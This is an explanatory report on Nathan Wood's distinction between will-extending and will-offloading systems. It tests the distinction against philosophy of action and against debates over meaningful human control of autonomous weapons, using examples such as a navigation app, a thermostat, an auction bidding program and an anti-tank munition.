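# Will-extending and will-offloading systems: when a machine carries out a person's intention and when it replaces it

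## What do "will-extending" and "will-offloading" mean?

A will-extending system is a machine or program that a person uses to do something they have already decided on. The person must also understand the system well enough to predict roughly what it will do. A will-offloading system is one whose output a person defers to instead of making their own decision. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) introduced both terms in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, an article on the control of weapons that the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published online in November 2025.

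A driver who types her sister's address into a navigation app is extending her will. She has already decided where to go, and the app computes a route, follows the traffic reports and sends her around an accident. Another driver has a free Saturday, opens an app that suggests outings, and sets off for the first one listed without asking himself whether he would like it. His app does far less than hers, since it plots no route, and he could close it at any moment. But he is offloading his will, because he used the order of the list in place of his own decision about where to spend the day.

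Wood classifies systems by whether they carry out a person's will or displace it, regardless of how much the machine does unaided. On this view, a weapon that nobody can call back may carry out a soldier's will, while software that only gives advice may displace an officer's. If we instead sorted such cases by how much the machine does unaided, the first driver would have given more away. Some guidelines on AI use similar reasoning. Prunkl notes in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI* that some of them tie the need to protect human autonomy to the arrival of systems that work without human supervision.

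### Will, intention, decision

Wood never defines "will", although the proposal depends on the word. In this report, it means a person's settled choice of what to do or bring about, together with the capacity to make such choices. An intention is narrower than this. It is a commitment to a particular act or result, and it guides what the person then does. A decision is the step that settles the matter and forms the intention. If the first driver decided at breakfast to visit her sister, for example, the resulting intention guided her when she bought petrol and typed in the address. Her will also includes her continuing ability to decide to turn the car round.

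The deployer is the person who sets a system's limits and puts it to use. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) take the word from the European Union's AI Act, which separates the deployer, who uses a system under their own authority, from the provider, who develops it or puts it on the market. In Wood's examples the deployer is usually a soldier or a commander. A decision support system is software that sorts information and recommends options but does not itself act. The Saturday app is a simple example. Armies use such systems to sift intelligence and propose targets.

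### What makes a system one or the other

Critics of autonomous weapons often demand that such weapons stay under "meaningful human control". This means that someone must control the machine in a way that makes its results attributable to them, which takes more than being present. Wood accepts this demand and resists only the strong reading that a human must direct or oversee the weapon while it operates. On Wood's account, a machine that extends a person's will is, for that reason, under that person's meaningful control.

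To extend their will through a machine, a user needs what Wood calls competence, which takes more than switching it on. They must know the system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will bring about, and they must know how to set limits that narrow the range of possible results. The tighter those limits, the more precise the outcome to which the person's will extends.

An example from Wood's office shows how little else the definition requires. Wood sets a thermostat to 72°F, and it runs the heating and cooling accordingly. Suppose a smarter thermostat instead senses how warm Wood feels and uses machine learning to keep the room *feeling* like 72°F. On a day when Wood wears a thick sweater, it cools the room. A colleague with a medical condition comes to a meeting that day, and the cold could make him ill. Wood concludes that the thermostat stayed under control throughout, even if nobody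 could have changed the setting since early morning. The fault was Wood's, for forgetting about the colleague. So a system can extend someone's will and still produce a result they would have hated. Calling it will-extending identifies where the result came from and doesn't imply that the system behaved well.

The definition of will-offloading, by contrast, depends almost entirely on what the person does. Wood writes that someone who simply defers to a machine "stops acting as an agent". They may still press the button, but they no longer make the choice. Wood's standard example is decision support systems, which become will-offloading once people trust them more than themselves and defer to them. Wood adds that the same goes for any other system people treat this way. Wood also grants that some decision support systems make their users better judges, and that design and training affect whether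 a system does this or leads people to defer.

If so, "will-offloading system" is shorthand for a system in a certain use. The essay *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* makes a similar point more explicitly. It sorts relations, not technologies, so one person's instrument may be another person's device. A mechanic who restores old cars knows what every part does and drives with that knowledge. Most drivers want the speed and could not explain the engine, though they may own the same model. Likewise, somebody could open the Saturday app wanting a castle within an hour's drive, read through nine of them, and pick the one with a moat. Wood's terms are also best read as sorting relations, although the word "system" suggests that the difference lies inside the machine.

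### In, on and off the loop

People who argue about autonomous weapons usually describe human involvement by position relative to a "loop". Wood follows the military usage, in which a human in the loop takes a direct part in the system's decision-making. A human on the loop can override the system at any time, but the system runs without their input. When humans are off the loop, nobody can guide or override the system after release.

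Baum and Laux define the first two positions more precisely, by the human's causal role. A human in the loop is a gate, because the process produces no output without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can stop or change it. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation presents the change from gate to switch as just one more step, although it is a change of kind. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

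A single car can put its driver in several of these positions. In Baum and Laux's example, the car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver may still be able to adjust in advance how readily it brakes. Baum and Laux count that as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop, provided the human can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. Wood's usage differs here, though more about terms than about facts. It considers only what a human can do after release, so a weapon with carefully chosen limits and no recall is off the loop.

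Neither vocabulary is enough to determine whose will is at work. Baum and Laux describe a person who has to click "approve" on every case and does so without judging any of them. That person is a gate and is in the loop, but in Wood's terms has offloaded their will. The first driver, by contrast, may pay no attention to the rerouting and still be going where she chose to go.

The driver's case raises a difficulty that Wood leaves open. Baum and Laux stress that whether someone is in or on the loop depends on the process in question, and the same seems true of will. The driver decided to visit her sister, but she did not decide to turn left at the church. One could say that the program extends her will about the destination and relieves her of deciding the route. Wood's treatment of weapons suggests a simpler answer, that the broad choice covers the particulars that follow from it. This is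 surely right for left turns, but it becomes less obvious as the particulars begin to matter to the person.

### Machines that do not decide

Wood's whole proposal assumes, without arguing for it at length, that present and near-future AI systems are not agents. They receive inputs and give outputs by executing processes, some deterministic and some probabilistic. Wood therefore avoids saying that a machine acts or decides and speaks of its "action-outputs", but warns that the ordinary words will slip in anyway. They do in the passage on decision support, where Wood writes that "the decisions are given by the AI-enabled system".

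The slip is understandable, because the premise makes offloading a rather strange idea. Offloading normally moves something from one place to another, as when someone offloads crates onto a lorry. But if machines cannot decide, then when a person gives up a decision to one, nobody makes it, and the machine's output takes its place. When a person defers to a colleague, the colleague at least decides. Wood does not spell this out, but it follows from the premise and helps to explain why the article treats deference to software as a loss of agency rather than a transfer of it.

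The premise also limits which machines the argument covers. Wood assumes that humans ultimately control the program a system runs, and sets aside systems that keep learning after release.

Wood also assumes that the researchers, companies and states involved act in good faith, meaning that they at least try to comply with domestic and international law. For weapons, this includes Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Wood reasons that no rule would matter if these actors were in bad faith, so there would be little point in discussing control.

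Requiring good faith is reasonable in an argument about which weapons are permissible, but the distinction between will-extending and will-offloading doesn't need it. Good faith bears much more on whether someone ought to use a system than on whether the system carries out what they decided. A burglar who programs a drone to cut a particular window has clearly extended his will, even though he is acting in bad faith. In Wood's own example, a man who fires blindly into the air has control of the gun but exercises it with criminal negligence.

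### Tools, memory aids and centaurs

Several older distinctions are easily confused with Wood's. The most familiar is between tools and autonomous machines. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold write about AI that extends human thinking, much of which they find in *non-autonomous* systems that people use as cognitive tools. Wood separates the idea of extension from the idea of a tool.

A machine can be autonomous even when a person chose its task. In *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, Dror and Harnad (2008) adopt the common-sense view that a system is autonomous if it can do what it does "on its own". By that standard, a toaster is autonomous once somebody has plugged it in, put in the bread and pressed the switch, although it was the person who chose to make toast. A machine that does much more on its own may still have got its task from a person in the same way.

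Psychologists use "offloading" in their own sense. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as using physical action to change what a task requires of the mind, so that it takes less mental effort. Standard examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture, setting a phone reminder for an appointment, and writing a shopping list. None of these requires giving up a decision. The shopper chose the eggs and the flour, and the list saves her from having to remember them. The list works even though paper has no memory in the human sense, whereas the problem with offloading a decision is that no one is there to make it.

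Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, come closer to Wood's idea. They distinguish cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator or GPS, from "cognitive surrender", in which a person stops working out an answer and adopts the AI's answer as their own. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) makes a related distinction between a user who questions and refines the reasons a system offers and one who accepts its conclusion without question.

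These theories are about answers and beliefs, while Wood's is about choices. A borrower might accept a chatbot's figure for the cost of a loan without checking it, then think hard about whether to take the loan. That borrower has surrendered a judgement but kept the decision. Another might do every sum by hand but surrender the decision by signing on the chatbot's advice. The difference is smaller when the facts nearly determine the choice. For example, an officer who accepts a program's identification of a vehicle as an enemy tank may have little left to decide.

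In a footnote, Wood acknowledges one related debate, over "centaurs" and "minotaurs". Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, coined "centaur warfighting" for teams of humans and machines. A centaur has a human head on a horse's body, so the human leads. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect more teams in which AI directs people, like a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. Their reason is mostly practical: AI has advanced faster at planning and identifying things than robots have at handling objects or crossing mud. They find minotaurs already in Amazon's warehouses, where handheld devices tell workers what to fetch and from which shelf, and in long-haul trucking, where software assigns drivers their routes.

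Wood says that humans who defer to decision support "have become minotaur". This description only partly matches will-offloading. A warehouse worker who follows the handheld device has not offloaded the decision about what to ship, because that decision was never the worker's. The employer made it, and the software may well extend the employer's will through the worker.

Centaurs, or human-machine teams, can also fail in the opposite direction, when the human stops making the decisions. Scharre's model case is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Military doctrine requires a human to authorise each engagement, but an operator who authorises whatever the system proposes is only formally in charge. When a soldier launches a weapon that nobody can recall, the human and the machine hardly work as a team after launch.

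### How far the proposal reaches

Wood calls the distinction "only a brief first look" and leaves the full account for later work. The article ends by applying the distinction outside the military, with examples that Wood does not develop. Doctors set limits on the systems they use, and insurance assessors decide how and when a tool may evaluate a claim. Teachers who bring AI into the classroom and artists who bring it into the studio make similar choices. All of them can arrange their use of AI so that it extends their will or replaces it.

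A medical example shows what the terms might add. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026), a long-term study of people who live with glucose monitors and automated insulin delivery, describes a shift from "decision-support" to "decision-substitution". It counts both instructions to the patient and actions the device takes by itself as decision-substitution. Wood's terms would divide this second category, because a pump that keeps blood sugar within a range the patient chose can extend the patient's will all night without prompting them, while an instruction the patient obeys unthinkingly can replace it. But the study also warns that users may come to assume "no alarm equals normal", and a patient who no longer has any idea what the pump is doing while it stays quiet would fail Wood's test of competence.

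## What makes a result the carrying out of someone's intention?

People often get what they wanted without doing anything to bring it about, as when rain falls on a gardener's beans on the day she meant to water them. Extending one's will through a machine takes more than a lucky match between intention and result, and so does acting on purpose without one. Philosophers of action have tried to work out what connects a decision to a result when a person brings the result about intentionally.

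### Deciding beforehand

Thomas Hobbes (1651), in *Leviathan*, described deliberation as alternating between wanting to do a thing and wanting not to, as its good and bad consequences come to mind. The will is the last of these wants, the one that leads directly to acting or not acting. Earlier wants are only inclinations, even if the person called one of them a decision. Deliberation ends when the person has done the thing or thinks it impossible, and until then they are free to do it or not. Hobbes thought that animals deliberate in the same way, and therefore have wills too.

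On this account, a person who releases a machine that nobody can recall exercises their will at the moment of release. An hour later they may regret releasing it, but they can no longer deliberate about it, because people deliberate only about what they think they can still change. Similarly, Wood writes that people who deploy autonomous weapons can alter the settings until the moment of deployment, or of "no return".

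But a will this brief doesn't suit most of what people do with machines. The driver who decided at breakfast to visit her sister would have had only an inclination until she set off. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats an intention as a longer-lasting commitment that settles a question, so that the person can stop reconsidering it and plan around it. Most intentions are also partial plans, which fix an end and leave the means for later. Somebody who decides in March to spend August in Lisbon need not have picked a flight, but she has to find some way of getting there by August, and she can't also accept a summer job in Leeds.

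Machines often fill in plans of this kind. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe AI systems that receive an end and some constraints from a person and work out the means. They point out that a driverless taxi could not serve the public efficiently if riders had to specify every action. Bratman's planners fill in their own plans, whereas the rider forms no further intention about the route. Still, partial plans help explain how the driver's will could cover the left turn at the church. She intended to go by some reasonable road and left open which one, so the turn falls within her plan although she never chose it. It is less clear what a plan covers when an AI agent fills in larger parts of it.

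Having even a partial plan takes more than having wishes from which someone could guess one. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, observes that a person can want something and believe that a certain step is the best way to get it without ever connecting the two. Suppose a shopping program infers from a man's browsing that he wants a tent and that he thinks the autumn sale is the time to buy, so it orders one for him. Even if he is delighted, the program did not carry out his intention, because he had not formed one.

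### Knowing what one is doing

*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question does not apply if the person can answer, "I did not know I was doing that." One action has many descriptions, and the person may know it under only some of them. In Anscombe's example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. He is moving his arm, pumping water, refilling the house's supply and poisoning the people who live there. If he knows about the poison and wants them dead, he is doing all four intentionally.

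Anscombe also held that people know their intentional actions without observing them. To explain this, she compared a shopping list with the list a detective makes while following the shopper. If both lists include eggs but the basket has none, the shopper made a mistake in his shopping, while the detective made a mistake in his list.

A woman who has watched her neighbour's sprinkler all summer may foresee exactly when it will come on, but she is in the detective's position, and the sprinkler does not extend her will. The neighbour, who set the timer for six, is in the shopper's position, so if the sprinkler stays off at six, the fault lies with the sprinkler or its timer. Wood's requirement that users reasonably foresee what a system will bring about does not distinguish these two people. The user must also have made a decision that the system's output can fit or fail to fit.

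Another of Anscombe's examples resembles an off-the-loop system. A man directs the construction of a building only by giving orders, without seeing the site or getting any reports. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, argues that he, not the workmen who carry the pillars, is the agent of the building work, because he settles what to do next at each step. His orders have to follow a sequence that would produce this particular house, so he could not just talk a little about the roof, then the doors, then the foundation.

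The director gives orders throughout, so he has to keep track of a site he can't see, which Anscombe admits would take a superhuman imagination. A deployer gives all the orders beforehand. Anscombe also says that the director must settle everything, while someone merely speculating about a building can leave points open. As a strict test of agency, this would rule out partial plans and every taxi ride. It seems more plausible that the person must settle only what makes the result the one they decided on, and can leave the rest to the workmen or the machine.

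Carrying out an intention may not require confidence of success. Özaltun recounts Davidson's objection to Anscombe that people can act intentionally without believing that they are succeeding. A skilled darts player may doubt that she will hit the bullseye and still hit it on purpose. Anscombe does set a minimum, which is that nobody can do one thing in order to achieve another while accepting that it won't work. Most people who use machines with variable outputs are somewhere between confidence of success and certainty of failure. They don't need to know which result they will get, but they need a fair idea of the possibilities, which is roughly what Wood requires.

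Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, worry that AI tools erode this kind of knowledge. They imagine a man who sketches a robot and uses an AI tool to draw its arm. When asked why he shaded the arm that way, he can only reply that the AI rendered it like that. A painter could at least explain an unpredictable bleed of watercolour by her technique. But the point about descriptions implies that the man's loss of knowledge is only partial, because he can still say why the robot has an arm, even though he cannot say why the arm has that shading. The tool carried out his intention if he only wanted an arm, but if he wanted a particular effect of light, he can only hope that the tool produced it.

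### The right result by the wrong route

Davidson held that an action is intentional when a person's beliefs and desires both justify and cause it. For example, a man saws a piano in half because he wants to throw it out of the window and believes that sawing it will help. But a causal connection alone isn't enough. Davidson discusses an example from Daniel Bennett, in which a man shoots at someone to kill him. The shot misses but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted the death and his shot caused it, yet he doesn't seem to have killed the victim intentionally. Philosophers call such a route from intention to result a deviant causal chain.

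The deviation can also happen inside the person. In Davidson's own example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding a man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens without his choosing to let go.

David Armstrong proposed that for a result to carry out a person's intention, events must roughly follow the person's practical reasoning. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would send a bullet into the victim, and his reasoning did not involve pigs. Davidson was not sure that the proposal could handle every case like the gunman's. For cases like the climber's, he despaired of spelling out how wants and beliefs must cause an action.

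Armstrong's proposal is a useful guide when a machine is involved, because things usually go wrong after the person has acted. But it implies that ignorance makes it easier to extend one's will, which can't be right. A driver expects her app to find roads and avoid traffic, and even an odd detour fits that expectation. Someone who has no idea how a system works expects no particular route, so hardly anything the system did could count as a deviation. The person therefore has to know enough about the machine to tell whether it worked or the result was a fluke.

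Even when a result comes about by a fluke, the person may still have done it. Davidson counts bringing about a result as a person's action if something they did caused it, whether by accident or by design. So the gunman did kill the victim, though not intentionally.

The same division applies to Wood's example of an anti-tank weapon. A combatant wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square. The weapon cannot reliably distinguish tanks from bulldozers, so the combatant sends it at night, when bulldozers are less likely to be there, but it hits a bulldozer anyway. Wood holds that the weapon was under meaningful human control because the combatant knowingly took the risk. That seems fair as a claim about control, but the combatant intended to destroy tanks, and destroying a bulldozer did not carry out that intention.

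### Can a machine be part of the mechanism?

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a study of moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza say that a person has guidance control of an action when it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own, even if the person could not have brought about anything else. In one of their examples, a learner steers a dual-control car to the right. Her instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had tried to go another way, but he never touches the controls. She guides the car, although it would have gone right anyway. Davidson similarly holds that when outside forces would have produced the same behaviour, it still depends on the person whether they do it *intentionally*.

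Wood claims guidance control over the office thermostat. This stretches the idea, because Fischer and Ravizza had in mind processes within a person, such as practical reasoning, and a thermostat responds to temperature, not reasons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have built on guidance control with a stricter requirement that the system itself track moral reasons.

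The answer depends on what we count as the mechanism. Neither a thermostat nor a hand responds to reasons by itself. Wood and the thermostat together respond to reasons early in the morning, when Wood can still think of the visiting colleague and change the setting. If the setting can't be changed after that, the pair responds for the rest of the day only to the reasons Wood thought of in time. A hand is different because its owner can usually stop it partway through a movement.

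An arrow is more like the thermostat. Davidson asks whether Odysseus killed Antinous when he shot the arrow or when Antinous died. Either way, Odysseus couldn't control the arrow in flight, but nobody concludes that he killed Antinous by accident. He could respond to reasons only until he let go of the string. A machine can take the arrow's place if the person was able to respond to reasons when setting it up.

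The mechanism must also be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza thought that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. Somebody could do this with a thermostat they have learned to use, but it is harder to see how they could with a system whose outputs keep surprising them.

### Getting others to do it

People also carry out their intentions through other people. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "proxy agency" for getting people with resources, expertise or power to secure a result on one's behalf. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig used it more narrowly, for cases in which one person's act counts as the act of another person or a group. For example, when a spokesperson announces a company's decision, the company has announced it.

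A householder who calls a plumber to mend a pipe is using a proxy in Bandura's sense. The householder gets the pipe mended, but nobody would say that the householder soldered it. Most machines are like the plumber. A thermostat can extend someone's will without any rule that makes its output count as that person's act. Bandura also warned that people use proxies to escape the work and responsibility of controlling things themselves, and may fail to develop their own competence as a result. So a person can use a proxy to offload their will as well as to extend it.

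A human proxy can also know things that the person relying on them does not. Zhang and Varshney borrow the philosopher Ben Laurence's account of how a ship's crew acts together in a storm. The captain knows the aim is to reach a safe harbour. A sailor hauling a rope may not see the whole plan, but can defer to somebody aboard who does. Zhang and Varshney argue that nobody can defer to an AI system like this, because it has no understanding to defer to. This is a serious problem for someone in the sailor's position, but much less of one for the captain, who already knows what the rope is for and only needs it hauled.

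In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm treats automated cars and weapons as partners in a collaboration that humans start, direct and supervise. He grants such machines a limited kind of agency, whereas Wood grants them none. This disagreement hardly affects whether a machine can extend a person's will, because a captain can carry out a plan through sailors, who are certainly agents.

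Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, argues that AI stands in an "extension relationship" to human action and is neither a mere tool nor something human-like. On this view, AI realises human purposes and draws on databases of human writing, which already carries human purposes. Noller calls intelligence "heteronomous" when its purpose comes from outside the system. Wood's will-extending systems fit that description, but their purpose must also come from the right person. Noller notes that filter bubbles steer users mainly for the builders' commercial benefit. Such a system realises human purposes, but not necessarily those of its user.

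### Five conditions

These accounts suggest five conditions a result must meet to carry out someone's intention through a machine. The list is a reconstruction, since Wood does not set it out and the older writers were not trying to define will-extension.

| Condition | Where it comes from | Does Wood state it? |
|---|---|---|
| The person has decided on something definite enough for a result to match it or not | Bratman, Anscombe | Yes |
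| The result matches the decision | Anscombe | Yes, for intended results, though control can survive a mismatch |
| The decision leads to the result by roughly the expected kind of route | Davidson, Armstrong | In part: the result must come from the decision, by whatever route |
| The person understands the machine well enough to foresee the range of results | Anscombe, in a weakened form | Yes, as "competence" |
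| The person can revise the decision and the settings until release | Hobbes, Fischer and Ravizza | Described, but not listed as a requirement |

Wood's account leaves a gap about how an intention must lead to its result. When the weapon works as planned, Wood writes, it targets each armoured vehicle "as a result of that willing, and in accordance with it". But the death of the victim trampled by the pigs also resulted from what the gunman willed and accorded with it.

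An online auction shows how the conditions work. A collector decides to buy a green glass lamp if she can get it for £200 or less. She enters its lot number and her maximum into the site's bidding program and goes to work. Whenever somebody outbids her, the program raises her bid, and it wins the lamp at £140. She never chose to pay £140, but her decision covered any price up to £200. She knew roughly how the program worked, and that she might pay more or lose the lamp. She could have changed her maximum at any time before the bidding opened. So the program carried out her intention.

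Now suppose she types lot 214 instead of lot 241. Lot 214 should be a brass coal scuttle, but somebody at the auction house has swapped the two labels. The program bids on lot 214, and the green lamp arrives. She decided to buy the lamp, got it at a price she accepted, understood the program, and could have changed her bid. The program also worked correctly, since it bid on the lot she entered. The only problem is how she got the lamp. She got it by luck, because two mistakes cancelled out, so the program didn't carry out her decision to buy it.

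The condition on understanding rules out a different case. Suppose the program has a default setting, unknown to her, that moves her bid to the next similar lamp after each win, and she comes home to find that she has bought four. At most one of those purchases carries out her intention.

The power to revise a decision is different from the power to prevent its result. Suppose her brother has arranged to buy the same lamp for her if she places no bid. She would have ended up with the lamp whatever she did, but she still bought it on purpose, just as the learner still steered the car. It would be different if the site had fixed both the lot and the maximum before she saw them, because she would have had no decision of her own to enter.

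The condition also applies only until release. If she notices in the photograph that the lamp is cracked after the bidding has opened, and the site no longer accepts changes, the program may win her a lamp she no longer wants. It will still have carried out the intention she had that morning.

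## Can a machine carry out a person's will when nobody is supervising it?

The collector's bidding program won the lamp while she was at work, but nobody would say she lost control of her money by not watching. Wood defends a similar view of weapons that keep selecting and attacking targets once nobody can stop them. On this view, the weapon's strikes carry out the deployer's will if the deployer understands the weapon and has set suitable limits. Many campaigners against these weapons disagree because they think human control ends when supervision ends.

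### A human in every attack

In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons and coined the phrase "meaningful human control". He wanted this control to apply to "individual attacks". Human Rights Watch made the same demand in 2016 and concluded that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could secure it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, found that the principle of meaningful human control had wide support but no detailed theory that lawmakers or engineers could apply.

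Wood calls the strict version of the demand "a ban in disguise", because requiring a human in every attack forbids off-the-loop weapons altogether. It would also forbid many of the systems that shoot down incoming missiles, which often have to fire without a human in or on the loop. It could even forbid some ordinary munitions. If a shell releases several warheads that hit different targets, each hit could count as an individual attack, and the crew that fired the shell can't know exactly what will be below when it opens. Wood adds that international law uses "attack" more broadly, and that it can cover a larger concerted effort.

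This argument shows that the strict rule forbids more than its supporters may want, but not that anybody controls an anti-missile gun. A critic could reply that people accept such guns because they nearly always hit missiles, whoever or whatever is in control. So Wood also has to explain how a person can control a weapon that they cannot supervise.

### The policy loop and the firing loop

Wood takes the explanation from Sean Welsh, who distinguishes two meanings of "the loop". In the policy loop, somebody defines the rules a weapon will follow, and in the firing loop, the weapon executes those rules each time it engages a target. Wood argues that meaningful control requires humans in the policy loop but not in the firing loop.

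The crudest way to set a weapon's policy is to choose its hardware. A drone that carries one grenade cannot bring down a block of flats, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. A weapon without a visible-light camera cannot pick out people by their race. The deployer can also program a weapon to shut itself down an hour after launch.

Limiting where and when a weapon operates helps more, because it keeps the weapon away from things it might mistake for targets. Wood's anti-tank weapon, modelled on two existing munitions, uses radar, microphones and seismic sensors, and it mistakes bulldozers for tanks. It would also mistake heavy farm machinery for tanks, so a responsible deployer could keep it out of farming areas or use it there only at night.

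Within those limits, the deployer sets the targeting parameters, which determine what the weapon treats as a target. They might require a match on every sensor, raise the confidence threshold, or upload a list of markings so that the weapon never strikes anything bearing them. These settings depend on the mission. For example, a tank crossing soft ground may produce hardly any seismic signal, so requiring a seismic match there could make the weapon ignore tanks. Adding a camera makes sense where tanks and bulldozers are likely to mix.

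In Wood's example, a combatant decides to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14. That decision includes the third tank from the left, even though the combatant never picks it out individually.

The word "every" makes this case easier than many real ones. If the weapon has one warhead and finds six tanks, the combatant's decision doesn't determine which crew dies. The decision can still cover the result if the combatant was content for the weapon to hit any of the six, just as the decision to drive to a sister's house covered the left turn at the church. If one of the tanks held prisoners, the combatant presumably would not have wanted the weapon to hit it, and the order should have included an exception.

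### What tighter limits achieve

A deployer can make a weapon's mistakes less frequent without changing the machine, by choosing when to use it, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a weapon engages 95% of the tanks and 60% of the bulldozers it meets. By day, when there are 10 tanks and 8 bulldozers in the area, it would engage 9.5 tanks and 4.8 bulldozers on average, so about 34% of its engagements would be mistakes. At night, the deployer expects the same 10 tanks but an average of only 0.2 bulldozers, because somebody leaves one running about one night in five. The weapon still engages 60% of the bulldozers it meets, but only about 1% of its engagements would be mistakes.

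The last line of the table adds a camera check, which by assumption cuts the rates to 80% for tanks and 5% for bulldozers.

| Invented deployment | Tanks engaged | Bulldozers engaged | Share of engagements that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 9.5 | 4.8 | 34% |
| At night | 9.5 | 0.12 | 1% |
| By day, with a camera check | 8.0 | 0.4 | 5% |

The camera makes the daytime mission far safer for bulldozer drivers, but the weapon now misses two tanks in ten. Deployers will often face this kind of trade-off, and how they resolve it is part of their decision.

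The 1% figure can also mislead, because it is a share of engagements and each mission involves nearly ten of them. The chance that a night mission hits at least one bulldozer is 12%. A commander who heard only "1% mistakes" might not understand what she was authorising.

These numbers measure how closely the results match the intention, not who is in control. A commander who knows nothing about the weapon and sends it out at night because she happens to be awake gets the same 1%, but only by luck, since she would have been just as willing to send it out at noon. The careful commander gets 1% because she knew about the bulldozers and acted on that knowledge. Wood's competence condition distinguishes the two commanders, because only the careful one understood what her limits would do.

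The careful commander also depends on the estimate of 0.2. If the farmers are working through the night for the harvest, her limits are much looser than she thinks.

### Grenades and blind fire

In Wood's view, a commander who sends the weapon out by day, knowing that a third of its strikes will probably hit bulldozers, still has meaningful control. She may be committing a crime, but the crime would be in how she uses that control.

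Wood supports this with the case of a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are shooting. He can't return fire effectively, and he knows civilians may be inside. If the blast kills one, he has caused something he didn't want, but he had control of the grenade. Wood thinks people can control the actions and processes they set in motion but can never fully control the outcomes. If having control meant fully controlling the outcomes, nobody would have control of anything risky, and nearly everything people do is risky.

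The man who fires blindly into the air is a harder case. Wood grants that the man has no meaningful control over where each bullet lands, but says that he clearly has meaningful control over his weapon. Wood argues that anyone who denies this must also say that a marksman loses control whenever the wind blows.

But the marksman has chosen a target and can allow for the wind. The blind shooter has decided only to fire, so his gun extends his will only as far as the noise and the bullets leaving the barrel. If a bullet kills a woman on a balcony two streets away, he is to blame, but he never chose her as a target, even by description. The people who asked for control over individual attacks were worried about who gets hit, so control of the gun, in Wood's sense, wouldn't reassure them much.

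The same goes for autonomous weapons with loose limits. A commander who releases one with the instruction to attack "anything that looks hostile" may satisfy Wood's account of control, if she knows how the weapon behaves. But her decision contains little that any particular strike could carry out. Specific limits, such as "armoured vehicles, D-14, between one and two in the morning", not only make the weapon safer but also make the decision definite enough for a machine to fulfil it or fail.

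### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set a higher standard. They extend guidance control from a person's mind to everything between the person and the result, including software, devices and other people.

Their "tracking" condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They explain this with a test, borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick, of what would happen if things were different. A weapon may hold its fire when there are children at the target. It tracks their presence only if it would have fired had there been no children, and would also hold its fire in other situations where there were children.

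A system can give the right answers without passing this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the program was detecting the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in a snowy garden as a wolf.

The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but think its use is the army's business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon fails the condition because nobody meets both requirements.

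Tracing is similar to Wood's competence but in one way easier to satisfy, because one well-informed designer is enough, whereas Wood requires competence of the person who uses the machine. Wood's version is better for deciding whose will a strike carries out, because if only the designer knows what the weapon will do, the commander who launches it is guessing.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that the weapons of their time would fail the tracking condition in unstructured surroundings because they couldn't, for example, distinguish a civilian from a civilian who had taken up arms. But they don't require supervision. They reject the view that a human must make a decision close in time to each attack, and say that a person can still have control over an effect that is distant in space and time. They also allow engineers to achieve tracking by simplifying the surroundings. If a driverless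 car can't deal safely with cyclists, a city can give it a separate lane. Sending the tank-hunter out at night simplifies its surroundings in a similar way. So their account could allow some of the weapons that Wood defends.

### Does the thermostat refute them?

Wood's counterexample is the office thermostat. The visiting colleague's medical condition was a moral reason to turn up the heat, and the thermostat couldn't respond to it, but Wood says the thermostat was obviously under control. If so, people can control systems that don't track their moral reasons. Wood adds that no international law requires a weapon to track reasons, since weapons aren't legally expected to decide anything.

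The thermostat example works against the view that the device itself must respond to every moral reason that comes up, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven may not hold that view. They discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They say the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the reasons, however bad, of the person who deployed it. By that standard, the thermostat tracks Wood's reason for choosing 72°F, so it is not a counterexample to the tracking condition.

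Other supporters of tracking would reject this solution. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must track normative reasons, the considerations that count for or against an action whether or not anybody has thought of them. On that view, the colleague's illness mattered even while Wood had forgotten it, so the thermostat was not under meaningful human control. Wood's example then rests only on the intuition that the thermostat was under such control.

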